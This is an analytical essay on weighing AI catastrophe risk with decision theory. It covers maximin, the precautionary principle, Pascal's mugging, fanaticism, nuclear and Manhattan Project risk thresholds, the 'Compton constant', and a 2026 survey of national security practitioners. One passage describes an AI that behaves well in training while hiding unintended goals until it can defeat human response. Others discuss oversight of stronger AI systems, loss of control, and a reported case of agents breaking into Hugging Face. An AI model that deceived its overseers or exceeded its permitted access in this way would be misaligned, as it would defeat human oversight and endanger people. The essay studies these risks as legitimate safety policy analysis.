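| Expected value | Proceed | Invest | Halt | Invest, using the average |
| Maxmin expected utility | Proceed | Invest | Halt | Halt |
| Maximin | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Minimax regret | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt |

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule allows for ignorance and still responds to evidence. If new research lowered the top of the range from 20% to 15%, the choice would change from halting to investing. But in this example only the top of the range matters. If a thousand experts said 0.12% and one said 95%, a person who included them all would halt. To avoid that, she has to decide whose estimates are credible enough to include, which is much the same as deciding how much weight to give them.

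Maximin and minimax regret are poor guides by themselves, because someone who followed either would make the same choice whether the danger was one in a billion or one in two. It seems better to state the weight given to each probability estimate, use expected value, and then check whether the pessimistic end of the range favours the same action. If it does, there is no need to keep arguing about the number.

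### The precautionary principle

People who want to restrict AI without relying on a probability often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its weaker form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out the argument that nobody should act because nobody knows what AI will do. But it doesn't help anyone choose between safety research and a halt, and judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires the calculation that the principle was supposed to avoid.

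In its stronger form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this can forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. For example, it would forbid a halt to AI development, since nobody can prove that a halt wouldn't backfire. Bostrom lists several ways it could. Work could move to secret military programs, the system that enforces the pause could become totalitarian, or chips could keep improving during the pause so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. Investing in safety also fails the test, because it leaves some danger in place.

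Philosophers have tried to repair the strong form by limiting when it applies. Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would use maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could not accept some outcomes of the other options. He adds that the threats must be realistic.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probabilities are too unreliable to use, the first of these conditions is met, so their argument helps the case for precaution as well as the case against it. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy 30-year-old may care little about getting superintelligence ten years sooner, but someone with a fatal disease may care a great deal. Marcus would also deny that human extinction is a realistic threat until someone explains how it would happen. Gardiner's version therefore doesn't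 clearly support a halt, although its support would be clearer if the halt were short and only postponed the benefits of AI.

Daniel Steel instead requires a precaution to be consistent, meaning that the standard of evidence used to justify it must not also rule it out. If a plausible story about AI escaping control is enough to justify a worldwide ban, then a plausible story about the ban leading to war is enough to reject it. Supporters of a ban have to raise the standard until the danger from AI meets it and the danger from the ban does not. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers those with lower costs. His version answers Sunstein's objection better than Gardiner's does, but applying it means comparing the strength of the evidence for each danger, which is hard without at least a rough idea of the probabilities. Regulators sometimes avoid the comparison by fixing a maximum acceptable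 risk in advance.

### When to wait for better evidence

In the example with three actions, a person who gives 0.12% and 20% equal weight has an expected loss of 6.03 units. Learning which estimate was right would lower that to 5.06, so this knowledge is worth about 1 unit to her. A perfect test of whether AI is harmless, dangerous but fixable, or too dangerous to build would lower her expected loss to 0.55, so the test is worth about 5.5 units. On these figures, finding out what the systems will do is over five times as valuable as finding out whose p(doom) was right.

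Waiting for a test makes sense only if the benefit of the result outweighs the harm of the delay, and real tests are imperfect. In one of Bostrom's models, a new system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Ignoring any safety work between tests, the estimated risk falls to about 20% after one pass and about 9% after three in a row. But a system with a 20% risk would pass all three about half the time. Such tests identify very dangerous systems well but don't reliably distinguish a 20% risk from a 5% one. Bostrom concludes that developers should launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

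It also helps to prefer steps that people can undo. A company that postpones releasing a model can release it a month later, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a new technology when its harm is irreversible. A pause may also be hard to undo. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. He considers this less likely when a leading company pauses on its own, because that pause ends when competitors catch up.

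The obvious compromise is to invest in safety and monitoring now and halt if a warning appears. Its value depends on whether the warning comes in time. With the same invented losses and a 20% probability of danger, this plan beats an immediate halt if a timely warning has more than an 11% chance of appearing in the cases where only a halt would be enough. If the probability of danger is 40%, that chance must be above 61%. A person who is very worried about AI can therefore reasonably reject this plan while a less worried person accepts it, even if they agree on how good the monitoring is.

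We may get no warning in time to act. Shulman and Thornley describe how an AI with goals its developers didn't intend could have reason to behave well in training and hide those goals until AI systems were powerful enough to defeat any human response. Such a system would pass its tests, and each pass would wrongly make people more confident that it was safe. Evidence about the system's internal workings, such as research on how it reaches its decisions, would be more useful than another test of its behavior.

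People may also see a warning and fail to act on it. Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if those in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision. He points out that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its competitors, so a company that waited until after a failed test to debate its response could use up its lead before deciding. Companies and governments would do better to agree beforehand which results would stop a launch and who has the authority to stop it.

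## Telling when a probability is too small to act on

In an expected-value calculation, high enough stakes can make up for any probability, however small. If we also count a million times as many future people as there are people alive today, the break-even probability for the $1 trillion measure falls from 0.125% to about one in a billion. Critics of the concern about AI compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger makes an absurd promise.

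### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill more people than anyone could write out as a number, even using every atom in the known universe. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but multiplying that number by the tiny chance that he isn't still gives an expected death toll that far outweighs five dollars.

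*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives numbers for a version in which the mugger offers a reward instead of making a threat. The mugger, who has forgotten his gun, asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic.

- The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal.
- Pascal sees a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise.
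- The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days.

The expected gain is 1,000 quadrillion days divided by 10 quadrillion, or 100 days, and the loss is one day. Because Pascal maximizes expected value, he hands over the wallet. A lower probability wouldn't have helped him, because the mugger could have promised more.

Pascal might have escaped by trusting bigger promises less. If he never assigned a promise of N days a probability above 1 in N, his expected gain could never exceed the one day he would give up. But Yudkowsky points out that this conflicts with the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, which make a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is. A short phrase can describe an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

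One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that paying might be just as likely to kill people as refusing. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With stakes this large, the two probabilities would have to be almost exactly equal for the threat not to affect the decision. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution, but he said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

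### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every alternative to expected value also has an unattractive consequence. In the paper's example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%.

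| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like an improvement, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 has exchanged a certain year for almost certain death that night. A theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three properties:

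- A *reckless* theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above any certain good, however small the chance.
- A *timid* theory sometimes refuses a tiny drop in probability, however much bigger the prize becomes.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always make the next trade attractive. If it is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, which is recklessness, or what philosophers also call fanaticism. Maximizing expected value leads to this whenever outcomes have no upper limit on how good they can be.

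### For and against fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless option. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who could either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into an exotic form of computing, with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. His intuition favors the malaria charity, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

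His main reason is that the alternatives make our choices depend on things we can't affect. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025) explains a version of the problem from Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose we can have either a 10% chance of creating a trillion happy lives or a 0.1% chance of creating a thousand. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that a distant planet will have a thousand happy lives in exactly the cases where our first option would succeed. Counting the planet, we are choosing between a 10% chance of slightly over a trillion lives and a 10.1% chance of a thousand. If a timid theory says that no prize is worth losing that 0.1 percentage points, it now favors the second option, although nobody on Earth can affect the planet.

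Fanaticism has strange consequences too. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads and creates two happy lives if that takes one flip, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite, so a fanatic prefers a new game to any result she could get. Kosonen describes how this could cost her money. Say she holds a ticket for a version of the game with one extra life in every outcome. She knows that once she sees her result, whatever it is, she will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh ticket to the ordinary game. To prevent that swap, she pays $50 now to keep a ticket she could have kept for free.

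Kosonen also draws on Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) to show that some principles used to argue for fanaticism contradict each other in games with infinitely many outcomes. It is debatable whether this matters for choices with finitely many outcomes, and she calls the whole debate inconclusive. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can set decision theory aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox. That is a sensible response to the mugger, but in less absurd cases we would still need to know when decision theory fails.

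### Where to put a cutoff

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Monton (2019) recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that people who maximize expected utility will sometimes have a high probability of needlessly ending up "poor and on death's door". Long shots pay off on average only over more tries than anyone can make in a lifetime.

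Wilkinson answers that this matters less for moral choices, because so many people make them that some of their long shots will succeed. His answer works better for bets on separate projects than for bets on a single event such as an AI catastrophe, which happens either to everyone or to no one.

Nobody has found a principled place for the cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, because such men don't worry about that risk. Beckstead and Thomas use 1 in 100,000 as an example and show that any cutoff causes problems. A 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a big enough prize would still beat any certain good, and saving one life with a probability slightly above the cutoff would be at least as good as saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability slightly below it.

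The result also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 1%, spread evenly over the roughly 27,000 days until then. The chance of it happening on any given day is about 1 in 2.7 million. Someone who ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 100,000 would ignore a catastrophe on each of those days, and so ignore the whole 1%. If she treated the catastrophe as one outcome, she would take it into account. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) argues that approaches which ignore improbable possibilities can't escape this dependence.

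Beckstead and Thomas consider a repair they call tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end, up to a total probability equal to the cutoff. The 27,000 days then count together, because extinction is equally bad on any of them. But the problem just above and below the cutoff remains. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the approach leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

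Anyone who uses a cutoff despite these problems should at least apply it to the total probability of a kind of harm. Otherwise a company could take a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks of killing everyone, ignore each of them, and end up with a total risk of about 0.1%.

### Is the worry about AI a mugging?

Buffon's cutoff is 100 times lower than a 1% risk of AI catastrophe, 500 times lower than the 5% median in the surveys of AI researchers, and about 12 times lower than the 0.12% that the skeptics gave in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes use the term for any case with high stakes, when it should apply only if the probability is also very small.

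People routinely take precautions against risks in the same range. The fire department attends a fire in roughly one American home in 400 each year, and most homeowners buy insurance. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% in a decade comes to more than 1% a year, at least four times the risk of a house fire. An estimate of 1% by 2100 is lower per year than the risk of a house fire, but it is close to the risk of dying on the roads. About 40,000 Americans die that way each year, so an American who would otherwise live to 2100 has a little under a 1% chance of dying in a crash before then. People wear seatbelts to reduce that risk, and few would call this giving in to Pascal's mugging.

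A skeptic can still object that nobody has good grounds for the 1% estimate, but that objection doesn't depend on the comparison with Pascal's mugger. The comparison does apply to someone who concedes that the probability may be only one in a trillion and argues that the stakes justify drastic action anyway.

### The chance of making a difference

A catastrophe can be fairly probable while the chance that any one person prevents it is tiny. Suppose AI catastrophe has a 5% probability, and a donation has a 1 in 50 trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The donation then has a 5% × 1 in 50 trillion, or one in a quadrillion, chance of saving the world. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the donation saves eight millionths of a life in expectation. If we also count 10 quadrillion future people, it saves about ten lives. Nearly all of the donation's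 value then comes from multiplying a tiny chance by a huge number, as in the mugging.

Longtermists, who think that improving the far future should be a priority, are the most exposed to this problem. Tarsney explains in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* that their case starts from the size of the far future. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* turns the argument into a new mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, rather than magic, and on the minute chance that an everyday act affects humanity's survival.

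The usual defense of acting on tiny probabilities is that we already do so, for example when we vote. Suppose a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 340 million people. The vote is then worth $34,000 to the country in expectation. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that counts against mainstream longtermist projects but not against voting, wearing seatbelts or making nuclear reactors safer. But he calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

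The example of seatbelts gives less support to acting on tiny probabilities than some longtermists have claimed. The chance that a seatbelt saves your life on a single short drive is below one in a million, yet wearing one is sensible, so the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill infer that gambles at such odds can be reasonable. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that people wear seatbelts to reduce their overall risk of dying on the road, which is much larger. It doesn't follow that they should make arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff.

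Voting is a better comparison, because a vote is a small part of an effort that is likely to matter. One vote will almost certainly change nothing, but a million more votes for one side could easily decide the election. If a million people each paid the mugger, their combined chance of a reward would still be about 1 in 10 quadrillion, because every reward depends on whether he has magic powers. So it helps to ask what everyone working on a problem could achieve together.

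In AI safety, one person's chance of making a difference could be quite large. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, each would account for a one-in-a-million reduction on average, or 8,000 expected lives, counting only people alive now. That is a better chance than the voter's. An extra person would probably add less than the average, because someone may already be doing the most useful work. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen argues that even people who treat small probabilities as zero should be longtermists.

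A vote can only help the candidate it is cast for, but efforts to make AI safer might also do harm. Safety research might speed up the development of dangerous systems, and a halt might move development somewhere people are less careful. If these efforts are about as likely to harm as to help, their expected benefit may be close to zero, even for a large group.

### How many future lives are at stake?

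The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that we should maximize expected value, but he disputes the huge numbers that go into the calculation. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he starts with a simple model in which humanity has the same chance r of going extinct in every century, and each century it survives has value v. If we survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

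v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

Removing all of this century's risk raises our chance of getting that value by r, so it is worth r × v/r, or v, which is one century's worth of value no matter how high the risk is. If a century contains 10 billion lives and the risk is 20%, the future after we survive this century holds 50 billion expected lives, not 10 quadrillion. The one-in-a-quadrillion donation would then save one twenty-thousandth of a life instead of ten lives. The future would hold 10 quadrillion expected lives only if the risk in later centuries were about one in a million per century.

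Thorstad's *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) describes three errors. The first is to treat a reduction in extinction risk over the whole future as if it were a reduction in this century's risk. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of surviving a billion years, the risk per century must be no more than about 1 in 2 million, so making only this century safer can't secure such a future. The second is to ignore background risk, since people who escape an AI catastrophe may soon die in another one. The third is to assume that as many people will be born as the planets or the galaxy could support, when populations may stay small or shrink.

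Defenders of the large numbers reply that the risk need not stay constant. Toby Ord, for example, argues that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period that it could end by learning to manage its new technologies. If so, surviving this century could be worth far more than v. Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect the risk to fall so far and stay there for so long.

Even someone who doubts that safer future should give it some probability. If there is a 1% chance that the later risk is one in a million per century, that possibility alone contributes 100 trillion expected lives, and the donation saves about a tenth of a life. This reply is mathematically correct, but its result depends almost entirely on the 1%. If the chance of such a safe future is only one in a million, it adds just 10 billion lives to the original 50 billion. We can't use past cases to determine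 which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

Thorstad's corrections make no difference to a calculation that counts only people alive today, such as Gowers's figure of eight million expected lives saved.

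## Setting a level of acceptable risk

Buffon asked how small a probability has to be before people can ignore it. Regulators of dangerous technologies ask, more practically, how high a probability of a given harm they will accept. They set this tolerance threshold first, and whoever creates the risk then has to show that it is lower. Regulators can apply this rule without putting a value on the future of humanity, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

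### Nuclear reactors

The usual example is damage to the core of a nuclear reactor. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power failure. They estimate how often each one happens and how often the safety systems would fail to stop it. They then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage, and can compare the total, called the core damage frequency, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. With about 400 reactors worldwide, a rate exactly at that limit would mean one damaged core every 25 years on average.

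Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that the United States "requires" reactors to stay below this figure. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) traces the number to a May 1987 letter in which its advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed it as a subsidiary objective. The commission's 1986 policy statement had set no numerical goal for core damage. The commission uses safety goals for general guidance and "not to make specific licensing decisions", and in June 2000 it declined to make preventing severe core damage a safety goal in its own right. Engels and colleagues also say that the country requires aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours, but they cite a progress report on a government goal. So even in these industries, the best-known numbers are closer to targets than to limits that force operations to stop.

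### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The other precedent comes from the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group in Berkeley whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, did a first calculation. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He said Emil Konopinski's better calculations had settled the matter before the first bomb test, in July 1945.

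The famous number appeared much later, in a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. In a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck says Compton would not have gone ahead if the chances of vaporizing the Earth were "more than approximately three in one million". She adds that calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

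Bethe rejected this account in the 1970s, writing that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. But Bethe himself dated Compton's interview more than ten years too early, and Time reported that after the war he had told a Senate committee only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

Later writers have also misreported the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, as does The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high.

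In a 1946 report, the physicists Konopinski and Teller and a colleague concluded that however hot a section of the air became, it would lose energy to radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. But Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that the report ends by calling further work "highly desirable". He presents the test as going ahead despite this doubt, although the report is dated a year after the test.

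So there is little reason to believe that anyone on the Manhattan Project set a threshold of three in a million. The episode is more useful as an example of how to show that something is safe. The physicists identified the mechanism that could cause the disaster and calculated that it would fail by a wide margin. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligent AI.

### Limits proposed for AI

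Engels and colleagues took a name from the story. They call the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control the Compton constant. If people face this danger repeatedly, and one failure is permanent, their chance of still being in control keeps shrinking. The time it takes to fall to one half is

half-life = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p),

where p is the Compton constant and τ is the time between one occasion and the next. If there is one occasion a year, a constant of 10% gives a half-life of 6.6 years, and a constant of 1% gives 69 years.

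The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the paper's four authors, told The Guardian that AI companies "have to calculate the percentage" before building superintelligence. He hopes that a figure several companies agree on would create the political will for international safety rules. His own figure was 90%. The paper is more cautious and leaves estimating the constant to future tests in more realistic settings. It uses games between language models to estimate how often a weaker AI system can successfully oversee a stronger one, but it doesn't say how high a constant would be acceptable.

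In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Stuart Russell proposed a limit on the risk of extinction from AI. He started from one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction is worse, he put its acceptable chance at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that present AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

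These numbers aren't quite consistent. Exceeding his limits by those factors means a risk of 0.1%, whereas the chief executives' estimates in the same article range from 10% to 25%. The 0.1% would match the lowest estimate if he were spreading a 10% risk over a century, but he doesn't say so. His starting point also varies. The journalist Tanit Koch reports him using one in a million for a meltdown, and the American objective for core damage allows a risk a hundred times higher than that, though a damaged core may not release much radiation.

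Russell's limit can seem lenient or strict, depending on what it is compared with. If a meltdown would kill 8,000 people, extinction would kill a million times as many. Reducing the limit for meltdowns in proportion would give one in ten trillion per year, far below Russell's. But forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004% by 2100, or roughly one in two million per year. Russell's limit would let AI add at most a fiftieth to that existing risk.

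The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is at the other extreme. Häggström reports that Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Aaronson accepts this much risk because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits.

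| Harm | Highest acceptable probability | Covers | Who proposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 | One reactor for a year | Advisory committee to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Bomb ignites the atmosphere | 3 in a million | The bomb project | Compton, according to Buck |
| Extinction from AI | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Apparently one year | Russell |
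| Extinction from AI | 2% | All further AI development | Aaronson |

Häggström warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry only about 0.06%. Since several companies release models, a limit that each applied only to its own models would not cap the total risk.

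AI companies have used another kind of threshold, based on a model's abilities. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, and says its main competitors have similar ones. OpenAI tested each model's abilities in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action, and rated each area low, medium, high or critical. The worst rating determined what the company could do with the model. Such a threshold is much easier to apply because it requires no probability, but it doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is with a model that passes.

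### What if nobody can measure the risk?

A limit as strict as Russell's one in 100 million a year is easy to apply even though estimates of the risk range from 0.12% to 20%. A regulator needs a precise estimate only if the limit falls within the range of credible estimates. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave 0.12% by 2100, which is still over a thousand times Russell's limit when spread evenly over the years. Aaronson's looser limit of 2% is hard to apply because it falls between the skeptics' estimate and the concerned group's 20%.

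When the evidence can't settle whether a system's risk is acceptable, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000, and reasonable estimates for a new system range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20. If a regulator has to show that the risk is above the limit, she can't, and the company can release the system. If the company has to show that the risk is below the limit, it can't do that either, and the release has to wait.

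Russell and Häggström want the burden of proof to fall on the developer, and there are good reasons for this. The developer creates the danger, knows most about the system and earns the profits, and nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would place the burden on those who want to restrict others. Their rule works well for harms that a society can observe and then correct, but with an existential catastrophe, the only conclusive evidence would arrive too late.

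But developers would find it nearly impossible to meet the burden by testing alone. A developer who runs n independent tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, she needs 30,000 such tests, and to show a rate below 1 in 100 million, she needs 300 million. The tests would also have to resemble real use. Häggström doubts that they can, because people keep discovering new abilities in models months after release. He adds that testing puts the testers at risk, since a company that wants to know whether a model is dangerously good at manipulating people has to let it talk to its staff.

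Theoretical arguments can also give only limited confidence in safety because, as Ord and colleagues stressed, the argument itself may be flawed. So with present methods nobody could show that a superintelligent AI meets Russell's limit on risk, and adopting the limit would in effect ban such AI until the methods improve. Russell seems comfortable with that. He thinks a safe superintelligence is possible, by "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the companies aren't on. But a government that wants a ban should defend it as a ban, including against the objection that it could backfire.

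Developers should have to prove that a product won't cause a catastrophe only if there is a credible reason to suspect that it could. No one expects such proof from a toaster company, for example. Marcus and other skeptics would say there is no credible reason to suspect that AI could cause human extinction.

### A survey that asked for both numbers

Few surveys have asked people both how large they think the risk is and how much risk they would accept. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, put both questions to 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, supported the survey, and the report's foreword presents the project as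 a search for a "Compton Constant" for AI.

For one question, respondents chose a range for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% chose at least 10%. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's web summary, 40% chose at least 5%. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

Another question was about the highest risk of catastrophe that society should tolerate to gain the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents would accept only a risk below 1%, while 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit, which leaves about 15% between 1% and 5%.

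The headline result compares the two answers. Of those who gave a concrete answer to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. That group had only 56 members, about half of the sample:

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share | People (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

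The middle row is ambiguous, because someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4% presumably chose the same range twice. The report is therefore wrong to say, in its discussion and in one chart heading, that most respondents think the risk exceeds their limit. About 25 people, less than a quarter of everyone surveyed, clearly thought so.

The answers about losing control are harder to interpret. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The web summary mistakenly reports the median as the share of people who expect this to happen. It also describes the scenario as one with "no way to regain" control, which comes close to an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Respondents who gave that a one-in-three chance while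 putting extinction below 1% must either expect people to survive under AI systems they can't control or have had something much milder in mind.

Of the respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before an AI with human-level abilities in every field, and 39% were skeptical. Their median forecast was 2032 for such a system and 2038 for superintelligence, though twenty of them thought superintelligence would never follow. In written comments, some said that no framework exists for acting on a warning. Others rejected the concept of human-level AI as a basis for policy and suspected companies of bending the definition to attract investors.

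The institute recruited respondents through professional networks and recommendations, and 111 of the 350 people invited took part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who see AI as an important policy issue are probably overrepresented. The survey closed before OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so respondents could well answer differently now.

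Since the respondents disagreed so much about acceptable risk, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions to forbid whatever the odds. The respondents agreed much more about that. For example, 96% said that only a human should decide to use nuclear weapons. People can set a rule like this without estimating a probability, but it covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

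### Who may accept the risk for others?

Aaronson is entitled to accept a 2% risk for himself, but a company that builds superintelligence accepts that risk for eight billion other people. Häggström notes that even his reckless taxi driver asked the passengers first. In his interview with Whitworth, Russell asked what gives people who want AI built as fast as possible the right to make humanity extinct "without asking us".

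In medicine, each patient can accept or refuse a risk through informed consent. Häggström doesn't think this can work for a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, but without one, some people would bear a risk they never accepted. He would settle for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough about it to judge. Even then, one country's voters would be accepting the risk on behalf of the rest of the world.

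The acceptable level also depends on what people get in return. Koch explains that we accept a small risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. With AI, the benefit is as disputed as the risk, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. The national security practitioners had to weigh catastrophe against "AI leadership", which mainly benefits one country. They might have accepted more risk for a cure for cancer, and would surely have accepted less for company profits. Economic models can't settle the matter, since in Jones's work the acceptable total risk ranges from 4% to about a third depending on how quickly extra money loses its value.

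### When developers state 10% and carry on

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is above every limit in the table, and so are the estimates of several people who run AI companies. Whitworth lists 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei, though Amodei's figure also covers outcomes short of extinction. Axios compares such estimates to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

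The companies' main defense is that others would build the technology anyway. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes every chief executive of a leading AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would replace its chief executive. He said one of them, whom he didn't name, told him that only a government could stop the race and that none would act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Nobody else can check Russell's account of these private conversations.

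The argument has some force for a single company. Suppose five companies are racing, with a total risk of catastrophe of 20%. If one quit, the risk might fall to 19% because there is less competition, or rise to 21% because the most careful company has left. Its choice then changes the risk by only one percentage point, and its leaders might sincerely believe that staying is safer. But all five can reason this way, and then the risk stays around 20%, which may be more than any of them thinks acceptable. Häggström compares this reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

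The belief has also helped to create the race. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders started it partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each new company may have been more careful than the last, but it also gave the others another competitor to keep up with.

Someone who accepts the argument should want a limit that binds every company at once. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Their employers have been less consistent. Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but according to Whitworth neither joined the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. International agreement may be more feasible than the companies suggest. Russell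 points out that China already makes developers submit their systems for government testing, and Häggström doubts that Chinese leaders want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do.

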